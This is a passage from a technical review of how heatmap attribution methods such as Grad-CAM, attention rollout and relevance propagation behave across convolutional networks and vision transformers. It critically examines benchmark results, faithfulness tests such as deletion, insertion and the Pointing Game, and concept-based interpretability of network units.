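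None of this explains the poor results on EfficientViT, which has no class token. Two papers with the same lead author give different causes. For the benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues measured EfficientViT's final spatial map and found it unusually flat. Over 20 images, the variation in feature strength between positions, relative to the mean, was 0.29 on EfficientViT and 0.56 on Swin. They argue that linear attention gives every position access to the whole image, which spreads the features out and puts Grad-CAM's peak in the wrong place. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, says that linear attention leaves Grad-CAM no final spatial map to read, which the earlier measurement contradicts.

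Access to the whole image can't by itself explain why Grad-CAM localizes poorly on EfficientViT, because ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-S also have it and Grad-CAM localizes well on both. Something more specific to EfficientViT must be involved, but neither paper isolates it by changing only the attention.

A test that doesn't use object outlines gives better evidence that the maps are wrong and that EfficientViT isn't simply relying on the background. In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues divided 50 images into segments, added the segments in 64 random orders, and averaged how much each one changed the output. These averages estimate Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit among contributors. The rank correlation between these estimates and Grad-CAM was 0.52 on Swin-T and 0.45 on PVT-v2, but only 0.08 on EfficientViT-B2.

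### Grad-CAM++ and its denominator

Grad-CAM++ gives each position its own coefficient instead of taking a plain average. For position (i, j) of a channel A, the coefficient is

α_ij = D₂ / (2D₂ + D₃ Σ_{a,b} A_ab),

where D₂ and D₃ are the second and third derivatives of the score with respect to A_ij. The danger is in the denominator. If D₂ is 1 and the other term is 0, the coefficient is 0.5. If the other term is −1.9, the coefficient is 10. At −1.99 it is 100, and at −2.01 it is −100. Near that point, a faint change in the image can multiply a weight many times over or flip its sign.

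If a logit is a weighted average of the channels, its second and third derivatives are zero, so Grad-CAM++ conventionally uses the exponential of the logit as its score. The coefficient then simplifies to 1 / (2 + g ΣA), where g is the gradient of the logit at a given position and ΣA is the sum of the activations. In ResNet-50, the activations come out of a ReLU, so their sum is never negative. Grad-CAM++ also counts only positions where g is positive, so the denominator can't fall below 2. A transformer's normalized tokens have both positive and negative entries, so the sum can be negative and the denominator can fall below 2.

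Only some transformers are affected. In the benchmark, Grad-CAM++ was far less stable than Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, with an average Max-Sensitivity of 17.18 against 1.94, but the two were equally stable on Swin-B. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the difference to global attention. On ViT-B/16, the softmax connects every patch to the score, so the denominator sums many terms of different signs, which can cancel. In Swin, each position depends only on its own window, so the denominator has few terms and they seldom cancel.

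The account is plausible for ViT-B/16, but it explains the contrast with Swin less well. The benchmark applied Grad-CAM++ to Swin's final map, and no attention layer comes between that map and the score. On ViT-B/16, it had to apply the method before the last attention layer, so the choice of layer could explain the contrast as well as Swin's windows could. Grad-CAM++ also failed on most images on MaxViT-S, where the benchmark again used the final map, so the method can fail even without a later attention layer. Running Grad-CAM++ before Swin's last attention layer and recording the denominator would help separate these explanations.

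### Attention rollout

Attention rollout builds up one table of influence, layer by layer:

R_ℓ = ½(A_ℓ + I) R_{ℓ−1}, starting from R_0 = I.

A_ℓ is the attention matrix of layer ℓ, averaged over its heads. I is the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection that carries each token forward unchanged. After the last layer, the user takes the class token's row and arranges its patch entries in a grid.

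The formula shows why rollout needs both a full attention table and a class token. Swin's window tables can't be multiplied together because the number of tokens shrinks whenever Swin merges patches, and EfficientViT has no softmax table to put into the formula. Even when the tables can be multiplied, the product has no row to read without a class token. SigLIP, a transformer trained on images and captions, has no class token, so Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) could not apply some attention-based methods to it in *LibraGrad*.

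Where rollout runs, the repeated multiplication tends to flatten the result. In the extreme case where every token attends equally to all tokens, the product after L layers is (½)^L I + (1 − (½)^L) U, where I is the identity matrix and U is the uniform attention table. With the 12 layers of ViT-B/16, only one part in 4,096 differs from uniform. Real attention is less even, but each multiplication still averages rows together, which helps explain why rollout's maps were so stable and nearly blank in the benchmark. Rollout also leaves out the content that attention moves, the perceptrons and the choice of label, so "dog" and "sofa" get the same heatmap.

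The LibraGrad experiments suggest that combining the layers in this way can lose information. In one test on a base-size vision transformer, Mehri and colleagues hid the highest-ranked parts of the image first and measured how much accuracy fell, with higher scores indicating a better ranking. Averaged over four image collections, the last layer's attention weights alone scored 43.1, rollout scored 35.1, and a random ordering scored 26.9.

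More elaborate versions of rollout replace the attention weights with better estimates of each layer's effect, but they can fail in a different way, by producing maps that are almost entirely zero. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) found that ALTI-Rollout's maps vanished like this on ViT Base, where it did worse than chance, yet the method was competitive on EVA Large. GlobEnc-Rollout's maps vanished on EVA Large but not on ViT Base. This happens because the methods multiply many small numbers, and ALTI-Rollout makes it worse by setting negative entries to zero. Both networks are vision transformers of the original, non-hierarchical kind, so their general design doesn't predict which method's maps will vanish. Mehri and colleagues got better results by running a method from each layer to the end of the network and adding the resulting maps instead of multiplying. One version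 left out the first half of the layers, which are noisy.

### Gradients, products and division

The plain gradient, |∂y/∂x|, exists for all these networks. What changes is how much it reveals about the score. A classic convolutional network made of convolutions, ReLUs and average pooling behaves, for small changes to the image, like one linear map plus a constant:

y = W·x + b.

The gradient is W. Multiplying it by the pixel values and adding the contributions of the bias terms recovers the score exactly. In the LibraGrad paper, Mehri and colleagues prove that this holds for classic convolutional networks but fails once a network multiplies or divides two quantities that both depend on the image.

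When a network multiplies or divides values that both depend on the input, the gradient times the input can fail to add up to the output. For f = x × x, the gradient is 2x, so the gradient times the input is 2x², twice the output. For f = x₁/x₂, the two gradients times their inputs are x₁/x₂ and −x₁/x₂, which add up to zero. Transformers use both operations. Attention multiplies the softmax weights by the tokens' contents, and both depend on the image. Layer normalization divides each token by the spread of its own entries, so doubling the token leaves the result practically unchanged, and the gradient times the input is close to zero. GELU, the usual replacement for ReLU, multiplies its input by a gate that depends on the same input.

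The proposed repair changes only the backward pass, so the network's predictions stay the same. It treats the attention weights, gates and denominators as constants, and where two similar branches multiply each other, it halves the gradient of each. In the same hiding test, this raised the average score of FullGrad+, a method that adds up contributions from every layer, from 48.1 to 62.8. The average for gradient times input, computed only at the image, rose just from 37.0 to 38.1, and its score on bone X-rays fell from 25.5 to 21.6. The paper calls the improvement universal, but the bone X-ray result contradicts that. The small average gain also suggests that unbalanced products and divisions cause only part of the problem with pixel-level gradients.

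Components other than attention also break heatmap methods. The repair helped on MLP-Mixer too, an image network that has no attention but uses layer normalization and GELU. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, also uses both, while ResNet-50 uses neither. In the HiLRP paper's tests, integrated gradients scored 0.92 in the Pointing Game on ResNet-50, 0.76 on ConvNeXt and 0.64 on ViT-B/16, which uses both along with attention. This order is consistent with all three components contributing to the problem, although the networks also differ in size and training.

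Rao and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on batch normalization. They multiplied gradients by pixel values and blurred the maps. Blurring made the maps much better at localizing on VGG19, a convolutional network without batch normalization, but not on ResNets, which have it. When they repeated the test on a VGG19 with batch normalization added, the benefit disappeared. Once trained, batch normalization is a fixed linear step, so it doesn't break the sum. They suggest that it does harm by centring activations around zero, which makes the sign of each contribution nearly random and leaves the real evidence in the biases. The experiment shows that batch normalization matters, but it doesn't establish that this is why.

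Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, divide the gradient of a transformer layer in a way that helps explain its noise. For a given image, a layer applies some linear transformation L(X) to its input X. The derivative has one part for L(X) itself and another for how L would change if the image changed:

derivative = L(X) + (change in L) applied to X.

The added term can be large and erratic even when L(X) is steady. The method discards this term, much as the LibraGrad repair does by holding attention weights constant. It then averages the remaining maps over slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image, because L(X) alone often shows a grid pattern mostly unrelated to the image.

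Part of that grid comes from cutting the image into patches. The first step of ViT-B/16 multiplies the pixels of every patch by the same matrix E. If g_i is the gradient at the token for patch i, the gradient at pixel p of that patch is

Σ_d E_dp g_{i,d}.

All 256 pixel positions in the patch share one g_i, and the neighbouring patch has a different one, so the map can change abruptly at the border between them. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports this effect in a related kind of gradient map. The maps from ViT-B/16 had visible squares, unlike those from ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which were trained in the same way on the same images.

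The evidence about attention windows is much weaker. Nishankar and colleagues hypothesize that VarGrad is extremely unstable on Swin-B because the noise it adds to the image can push tokens across a window's edge. This seems unlikely, because a token's window depends on its position and noise changes only the pixel values. VarGrad was also unstable on ViT-B/16 (Max-Sensitivity 16.4), which has no windows. Nishankar and colleagues also noticed a fine texture in Swin's gradient maps that lines up with the windows, but they describe this as an observation by eye. The larger square blocks in Swin's Grad-CAM maps come from the maps' low resolution, not from the windows, and they also appear with PVT-v2.

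### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation aims to keep the property that gradients lose in transformers. As it passes the logit backwards, the total must stay the same at every layer:

Σ_j R_j (one layer) = Σ_i R_i (next layer) = y.

This property is called conservation. If it holds all the way to the pixels, each pixel's score is a share of the logit. For a linear step with inputs a_j and weights w_ij, the basic rule divides the relevance of each output in proportion to what each input contributed:

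R_j = Σ_i (a_j w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_ik) R_i.

In the small network with average pooling, the contributions were 1 from the top left and −0.5 from the bottom right. The rule assigns exactly those values, and they add up to the logit of 0.5.

Attention needs rules of its own, and AttnLRP supplies them. Where attention multiplies its weights A by the tokens' contents V, half the relevance goes to each. For the softmax, AttnLRP uses a linear approximation. If Z_ij is the raw attention score that the softmax turns into the weight A_ij, then

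R(Z_ij) = Z_ij [R(A_ij) − A_ij Σ_k R(A_ik)].

The raw score is a product of two vectors, the query and the key, so its relevance is again split in half. Layer normalization passes relevance through unchanged.

The softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance in general. If all the raw scores in a row are equal, the relevance passed back through that row adds up to zero, however much came in. In tests for the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues found that AttnLRP's treatment retained 29% of the relevance, while treating the attention weights as constants and sending all the relevance through V retained 82%. The softmax rule gave better localization on ViT-B/16, so there is a trade-off between localization and conservation.

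### When relevance disappears without a warning

Hierarchical transformers have a worse problem. AttnLRP lacks rules for some of their steps, such as merging patches, so the software uses ordinary gradients instead. Gradient times input sums to nearly zero across layer normalization, so a single normalization layer without its special rule can reduce the total relevance to almost nothing. Each cell in the table gives the Pointing Game score, then the sum of the pixel relevance divided by the logit, which would be 1 if relevance were exactly conserved.

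| Network | AttnLRP with missing rules | HiLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 / 3.08 | 0.96 / 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.80 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.38 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.16 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.35 |

On four networks the relevance sums to zero, and on Swin-B the sum is three times too large. Most of the heatmaps still peak on the object. A map whose positive and negative values cancel still has a brightest pixel, and rescaling the map for display hides its total, so nobody would notice the fault from the picture or its Pointing Game score. The fault can also come from a small software detail. In a widely used library of image networks, some normalization layers are variants of a standard layer, and a rule attached to the standard layer is not applied to them. The HiLRP software therefore stops with an error if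 any such layer runs without its rule.

HiLRP, short for hierarchical layer-wise relevance propagation, was published in September 2026. It starts from the observation that newer vision transformers mostly rearrange a few kinds of operation. Nishankar and colleagues sort them into four types:

- Linear maps have fixed weights, and relevance follows the proportional rule.
- Bilinear mixing multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. HiLRP holds one constant and sends all the relevance through the other.
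- Normalization and gating divide or multiply a quantity by something computed from it. HiLRP treats the divisor or gate as a constant.
- Reindexing moves values around without combining them, as when Swin shifts its windows, and the relevance moves back the same way.

If each step conserves relevance, so does any chain of such steps. A new network then needs no new derivation, as long as each of its parts fits one of the types. Patch merging, for example, joins four neighbouring tokens end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix, which is reindexing followed by a linear map. PVT-v2 reduces the number of tokens in essentially the same way.

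*Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, which appeared in June 2026, describes relevance propagation for a weather model built on Swin V2, with a handwritten step that returns relevance to its original position after each window shift. The HiLRP paper's claim that no one had published rules for the operations that make a network hierarchical is therefore too strong, at least for windows. HiLRP's contribution is a general scheme that covers many designs.

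HiLRP's conservation is also far from exact at the pixels. The totals in the table range from 0.13 to 0.77, and on EfficientViT-B1 most of the logit never reaches the image. Nishankar and colleagues verified near-exact conservation for the separate operations in a high-precision test version, and they attribute the loss to a setting called γ. In practice, HiLRP replaces each weight w in the proportional rule with w + γ·max(w, 0), which favours positive contributions and makes the map less noisy. They use γ = 0.25 in most places, but the theory doesn't determine that value. On EfficientViT-B2, setting γ to zero makes the total relevance grow sharply.

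The choice of γ affects how good the heatmap looks on convolutional networks too. Rao and colleagues found that relevance propagation localized poorly at the input image with γ up to 0.01 and well with larger values. They attribute this to a large γ suppressing negative contributions in the middle of the network, so that the last layer's good localization carries back to the pixels almost by construction. They also showed that relevance propagation can produce different maps for two networks that compute exactly the same function, and can give a high score to a pixel with no influence on the output. Conservation doesn't rule this out, because even a map that gave the entire logit to one corner pixel would conserve it.

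Agreement with the Shapley estimates is a more independent test, since HiLRP's rules do not guarantee it. HiLRP's rank correlation was 0.53 on Swin-T, 0.53 on PVT-v2 and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2. The first two are within the margin of error of Grad-CAM's results, but on EfficientViT-B2 HiLRP is clearly better than Grad-CAM, which scored 0.08. The comparison doesn't include AttnLRP with its missing rules, so it is still unknown whether the maps that sum to zero are worse at showing which regions matter or only unusable as shares of the logit.

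HiLRP does less well on the original design, ViT-B/16, where its Pointing Game score was 0.70, compared with 0.78 for AttnLRP and 0.93 for Grad-CAM. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that global attention spreads the relevance out. But HiLRP scored 0.90 on DeiT, which has the same basic architecture but was trained differently, so attention alone can't explain the low score.

Some networks fall outside the four types. MobileViT-v2 normalizes over the whole spatial map, which makes every position depend on every other. Treating the spatial mean as a constant, by analogy with the rule for layer normalization, made localization worse and did not improve conservation, so the right rule is still unknown. Image models built on state-space recurrences mix tokens by updating a state instead of multiplying by attention weights, so they would need a fifth rule.

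## Is the difference in the model, the method or the test?

When a heatmap method scores worse on one network than on another, the method may be less suited to that network, or the two networks may use the image differently. The test may also favor one network over the other. Large, central objects distort the Pointing Game in this way. The usual tests of faithfulness have a similar weakness because they damage the image, and some networks are more robust to damage than others.

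### How deletion and insertion tests work

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced both tests in *RISE* (2018), along with the heatmap method of the same name. In a deletion test, the researcher replaces the brightest few per cent of pixels in the heatmap with a fill such as black, runs the network again, and records the probability of the label. The researcher then replaces the next few per cent, and so on until none of the image is left. The score is the area under the resulting curve,

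Deletion = ∫₀¹ P(c | x with the brightest fraction f replaced) df,

where c is the label and x is the image. If the heatmap has found the pixels that the network relies on, the probability falls early and the area is small. An insertion test starts with nothing but fill and adds the brightest pixels first, so a larger area is better.

Suppose a network gives "beagle" a probability of 0.9. With a good heatmap, the probability might fall steadily to 0.1 over the first 20% of pixels deleted and stay there, for a score of 0.18. With a poor heatmap, it might fall steadily to zero over the whole image, for a score of 0.45. Now take a second network whose probabilities are always two-thirds as high. With an equally good heatmap it scores 0.12, which looks better only because the network is less confident. This is one reason Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality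 of Vision Models*, argue that deletion tests of this kind can't be used to compare models.

The choice of fill matters even for a linear model. Take f = x₁ + 3x₂ and a two-pixel image with x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 1. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the output by 6, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 3, so a good heatmap should rank the first pixel higher. If the test instead adds the same amount of noise to either pixel, the second changes the output three times as much and should rank higher. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that for linear models, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE get the best deletion scores when the fill is zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get the best scores when the test adds noise.

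Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 methods on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and the deletion rankings changed with the fill on both. Insertion rankings were steadier, but 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the network's usual inputs. None of the common fills they tested both removed the information and kept the image similar to those inputs. With most fills, the network assigned a class with high confidence to an image made only of the fill. They reduced the problem by designing a fill for each network, optimizing an image until the activations of the network's second-to-last layer were close to zero.

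According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharper heatmaps do better in the deletion test and more spread-out heatmaps do better in the insertion test. *EvalAttAI* (2023) found that the methods with the best deletion scores can have the worst insertion scores. Sharpness affects comparisons between architectures because the architecture often sets the heatmap's resolution. Grad-CAM's heatmap has 7 by 7 cells on Swin, for example, while rollout's has 14 by 14 on ViT-B/16.

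### Hiding part of an image

A convolutional network's filters need a number at every position, so a researcher who removes part of an image has to fill the gap with something, and the network treats the filling as part of the picture. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs and found that ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards classes such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions had largely stopped matching what was still visible. They changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias.

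With the original vision transformer, researchers have the better option of dropping the tokens for the hidden patches. This works because attention can handle any number of tokens and each token includes its patch's position. When Jain and colleagues did this with ViT-S, a small vision transformer, its prediction usually stayed the same or changed to a related class. Dropping tokens is harder in a hierarchical transformer such as Swin, whose windows and patch merging are designed for a complete grid.

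Missingness bias can prevent a faithfulness test from distinguishing a network's own explanations from random ones. Jain and colleagues used LIME to explain the predictions of ResNet-50 and ViT-S, removed the top-ranked patches, and counted how many predictions changed. They tested each network with its own explanations, those from a copy trained from a different random start, those from the other architecture, and random ones. On ResNet-50, all four changed predictions at about the same rate. On ViT-S, the network's own explanations worked best, while ResNet-50's explanations and the random ones had little effect.

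Training is part of the cause. After Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out at random, its own explanations clearly beat random ones. But architecture probably matters too. The original ResNet-50 and ViT-S were both trained with only basic data augmentation, yet ViT-S was much less biased, even when the researchers blacked out its patches instead of dropping tokens.

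A network that is robust to missing patches creates the opposite problem. If hiding the dog's head barely changes the output, a deletion test gives a low score to a heatmap that correctly highlights the head. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the uninformative Faithfulness Correlation scores on newer transformers to this robustness, although the small number of altered pixels could also explain them.

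### How networks combine evidence

Networks also differ in how much of an image they need. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) divided each of 5,000 photographs into 49 patches and blurred all but a few. They searched for the smallest sets of visible patches that kept the label's probability to at least 90% of its value for the full image. They then removed patches from each set one at a time and counted the subsets, or sub-explanations, that still kept at least half of the original probability.

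| Network | Sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Sub-explanations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues call a network compositional if it adds up evidence from many patches, so that losing one lowers its confidence only a little. They call it disjunctive if any of several small combinations of patches is sufficient, but each combination fails when it loses a patch. Judged by the number of sub-explanations, ordinary transformers and ConvNeXt are compositional and the other convolutional networks are not. The evidence that convolutional networks have more alternative combinations is weaker, since the older ones have fewer sufficient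 combinations than DeiT-S.

Normalization and training both have large effects, and attention is not the main cause of the difference. Jiang and colleagues trained versions of ConvNeXt and Swin with smaller filters or windows, then replaced layer normalization with batch normalization. The number of sub-explanations fell from 3,090 to 673 in ConvNeXt and from 4,276 to 943 in Swin, a drop of 78% in both. Larger sets have more subsets, which could distort these counts, but the average set size was almost the same in the two ConvNeXt versions (6.6 and 6.5 patches). Batch normalization rescales each channel separately, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this lets a few very active channels dominate the prediction. Training had a similarly large effect. The distilled DeiT-S, which learned partly by imitating a convolutional network, had 81% fewer sub-explanations than the ordinary version.

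Disjunctive and compositional networks could get different deletion scores even if their heatmaps are equally accurate. In a disjunctive network, the probability may stay high until the test has removed part of every combination of features that is sufficient for the prediction, while in a compositional network it may fall gradually from the start.

Different networks may also need different heatmaps. Jiang and colleagues made heatmaps for one network and used them in insertion tests on another. Heatmaps from older convolutional networks worked well on every type of network, but heatmaps from ConvNeXt worked much worse on the older convolutional networks. When a method highlights different regions on two architectures, it may be correctly showing that they use different evidence.

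### The wafer-inspection study

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (May 2026), Jia, Zhao and Li propose a general rule for matching methods to networks. Their native-readout hypothesis is that a heatmap is more faithful the more directly it reads the operations the model uses to reach its decision. They count attention rollout as direct because it reads the attention weights that bring information to the class token, and Grad-CAM as indirect because it estimates importance from gradients.

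They derived five predictions from this. Direct methods should get better deletion and insertion scores. The models' faithfulness ranking should not depend on their accuracy, and should stay the same however training is randomized. A black-box method, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, should shrink the differences between models. Finally, Grad-CAM should work well on Swin, even though Swin is a transformer.

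The images were maps of silicon wafers, 64 pixels wide, that mark each chip as working or defective. The models had to name the pattern of defects, such as a ring or a scratch, or report that there was none. Jia and colleagues trained four models from scratch, three times each:

- DenseNet121 is a convolutional network without attention.
- ResNet18+CBAM is a convolutional network with added modules that reweight its channels and positions.
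- Swin-Tiny is a small version of Swin.
- ViT-Tiny is a small vision transformer of the original design.

The paper used rollout on ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM on the other three models. Its main test filled deleted pixels with zero, the value that marks the area outside the wafer. The table gives deletion scores, for which lower is better. The first column averages three training runs, and the others come from one run per model.

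| Model and method | Zero fill | Random order, zero fill | RISE, zero fill | Blur fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

With zero fill, rollout on ViT-Tiny was far ahead, leading in all three training runs and in eight of the nine classes. ViT-Tiny was the least accurate model, but its extra mistakes don't explain the gap, because rollout on ViT-Tiny also led on the 140 wafers that all four models classified correctly.

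On both convolutional networks, Grad-CAM did no better than deleting pixels in random order, as the random column shows. Its heatmaps for ResNet18+CBAM highlighted nearly the same upper-left area on every wafer. Low resolution may be part of the reason, since Swin's final map has only two by two cells on images this small. Because the study compares rollout with a method that mostly failed on these images, its result is poor evidence about larger images, where Grad-CAM often works well.

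It is also debatable which method is more direct. In ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM uses the map that feeds the classifier, while rollout leaves out all of the model's computation except the attention weights. Someone could reasonably call Grad-CAM the more direct method here, and the hypothesis would then predict the opposite result.

The study includes Swin-Tiny to separate the effects of attention and readout. Swin-Tiny uses attention, as ViT-Tiny does, but ends with a spatial map, as the convolutional networks do. Its score was closer to theirs than to ViT-Tiny's, and Jia and colleagues conclude that readout determines whether Grad-CAM suits a model. But Swin-Tiny and the convolutional networks were also tested with the same heatmap method, which could explain their similar scores. In the run with a random comparison, Grad-CAM scored 0.440 on Swin-Tiny and random order scored 0.475, so Grad-CAM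 barely worked there either. The stronger evidence for readout is that rollout can't run on Swin.

Jia and colleagues tried other methods on ViT-Tiny to find out how much of the gap was due to rollout. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, no better than chance, and the last layer's attention weights alone scored 0.367. From these scores, they estimate that reading attention directly accounts for about 42% of rollout's advantage and combining all the layers for about 52%. The first estimate is doubtful because they applied Grad-CAM at the last layer. Their example map is blank, which they say is expected for a network that isn't convolutional, but Grad-CAM also produces a blank map when it reads the final patch tokens. An earlier layer might have given a much better score.

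Results from RISE, the black-box method, limit the hypothesis further. With 4,000 random masks per image, RISE scored between 0.091 and 0.130 on all four models, so the large gaps came mostly from the heatmap methods rather than the models. But RISE scored less than half as much as rollout on ViT-Tiny, so direct access to a model's operations doesn't guarantee the most faithful heatmap. RISE had an advantage in this test because it hides pixels by setting them to zero, as the test does.

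When Jia and colleagues filled deleted pixels with a blurred version of the wafer instead of zeros, both convolutional networks overtook both transformers. They describe ViT-Tiny as the worst under blur, although Swin-Tiny is slightly worse in their figures. Neither fill is clearly right, because zeros can produce wafers with holes that never occur in the data and blur may leave much of the defect pattern visible. They report no random baseline for blur, so it is unclear whether any of the heatmaps beat chance there.

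The ranking also changed on a second dataset, MVTec AD, which contains photographs of manufactured objects with and without defects. These models were pretrained, and each was trained once. With zero fill, Grad-CAM on ResNet18+CBAM scored best at 0.413 and rollout on ViT-Tiny scored worst at 0.770. The models' scores with RISE were no longer close, ranging from 0.656 to 0.938. Jia and colleagues suggest that ViT-Tiny's lower accuracy made its attention less focused, but ViT-Tiny was also the least accurate model on the wafers, where rollout scored best. Rollout's heatmaps overlapped most with the defects despite their poor deletion score, so a heatmap can locate a defect without accurately ranking pixels by their effect on the model.

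The hypothesis is still useful in practice, because a network's readout and form of attention determine which methods can run properly on it. Knowing only that the network is a transformer isn't enough. Rollout also found pixels that mattered to ViT-Tiny on the wafers, at least when the test replaced them with zeros. But the broader claim that a more direct method gives a more faithful heatmap doesn't hold across the fills and datasets in the study.

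### Tests with fewer of these faults

Researchers can avoid testing a network on unfamiliar images by training it on images with parts missing. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built a dataset of 50 cartoon bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They removed parts from many of the training images and counted every species that fitted the remaining parts as a correct answer. Removing a wing in the test therefore produces a kind of image the network was trained on.

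To estimate the true importance of each part, they removed it and measured how far the label's score fell, then checked whether the heatmap ranked the parts in the same order. They also made heatmaps for two other species, each of which shared a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture. Each heatmap should favour the parts that species shares with the bird. Each cell in the table gives the score for ranking, then the score for telling species apart. Chance is 0.5 for both.

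| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.55 / 0.78 | 0.70 / 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.56 / 0.61 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.92 | 0.59 / 0.98 | 0.65 / 0.91 |
| Rollout | cannot run | cannot run | 0.76 / not applicable |

All three methods that run on every network ranked parts worse on ResNet-50 than on VGG16 or ViT-B/16. Grad-CAM's ranking score differs more between the two convolutional networks than between VGG16 and the transformer, so a single convolutional network does not represent all convolutional networks well. On ViT-B/16, rollout leads Grad-CAM by only 0.06, much less than on the wafers.

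On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM ranks the parts fairly well, but the differences between its heatmaps for different species are no more accurate than chance. A test that only checks whether a heatmap falls on the main object could easily miss this.

FunnyBirds is limited because its images are much simpler than real photographs, the birds' parts are small enough to put coarse heatmaps at a disadvantage, and the study includes no hierarchical transformers. Removing one part at a time also misses cases where two parts matter only in combination.

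In 2024, Hesse and colleagues adapted the idea to real photographs. They fine-tuned each network with one random patch blanked out in half of the training images, then deleted single patches and compared the drops in the label's score with the heatmap's ranking of the patches. Because the test uses only the order of the patches, a less confident network gains no advantage. Fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy on intact images. On images missing their most damaging patch, it raised accuracy from 42% to 54% for ResNet-50 and from 58% to 65% for ViT-B/16. Some of the damage in an ordinary deletion test therefore comes from the network's unfamiliarity with missing patches, and this effect is larger for the convolutional network. However, the test evaluates heatmaps for the fine-tuned network, which may differ slightly from the original.

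In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a check that avoids fills and outlines by randomizing the network's weights. As Picard and colleagues describe it, the researcher gradually replaces the trained weights with random ones and watches the heatmap. If the heatmap hardly changes, it depends mainly on the image and reveals little about what the network learned. The check can rule out a bad method, but passing it doesn't show that a method is good. The Grad-CAM maps in the wafer study might well pass even though they barely respond to the wafer. They lit up different areas on the two convolutional networks, so they probably depend on the weights.

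Another useful check is to compare a heatmap with the result of a black-box method. If the two disagree strongly on one network but agree on others, the heatmap method may be at fault on that network. Comparison with the Shapley estimates showed Grad-CAM's poor results on EfficientViT in this way. But black-box methods also hide parts of the image, so the comparison should use several fills for the hidden parts and include a random heatmap. RISE, a black-box method, had poor deletion scores on MVTec AD, and finer masks did not fix them.

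## Are the units of newer vision models harder to understand?

People find it slightly harder to predict what excites a unit in ConvNeXt or a vision transformer than in GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014. But the differences are small, and the ranking of the networks depends on how researchers measure this difficulty. Training matters at least as much as architecture. People could locate what a feature responds to much better in a vision transformer that learned from labelled images than in DINOv2, a vision transformer of the same size and nearly the same design that learned without labels.

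### Counting the units that match a concept

Bau and colleagues designed Network Dissection partly to compare networks. Their labelled images, a collection called Broden, combine five earlier datasets and cover 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. For each image x, the method compares the region where channel k is most active, M_k(x), with the outlined area for concept c, L_c(x). It adds up the areas over all the images before dividing:

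IoU_{k,c} = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

Suppose a channel's regions cover 1,000 pixels, the outlines of dogs cover 3,000, and 400 pixels belong to both. The combined area is 3,600 pixels, so the overlap is 400/3,600, or 0.11. This is above the threshold of 0.04, so the channel counts as a dog detector. If several concepts pass the threshold, the channel gets the label with the highest overlap. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its channels detect, so ten dog detectors count once.

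In the last convolutional layer, ResNet's channels matched the most concepts, followed by those of VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in the longer paper *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, placed DenseNet between ResNet and VGG. They suggest that deeper networks are more interpretable. However, a layer with more channels has more chances to match a concept, and the last layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048 channels while that of VGG-16 has 512. They found that VGG matched the most concepts per channel. Widening AlexNet's last layer from 256 to 768 channels also let it match many more concepts, with almost no change in accuracy.

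Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet's channels to test whether single channels are worth studying. The full rotation cut the number of detected concepts by 80%, and partial rotations cut it by less. The number would have stayed about the same if random combinations of channels were as meaningful as single channels, as earlier research had found. Concepts therefore line up with AlexNet's channels far more often than with arbitrary directions.

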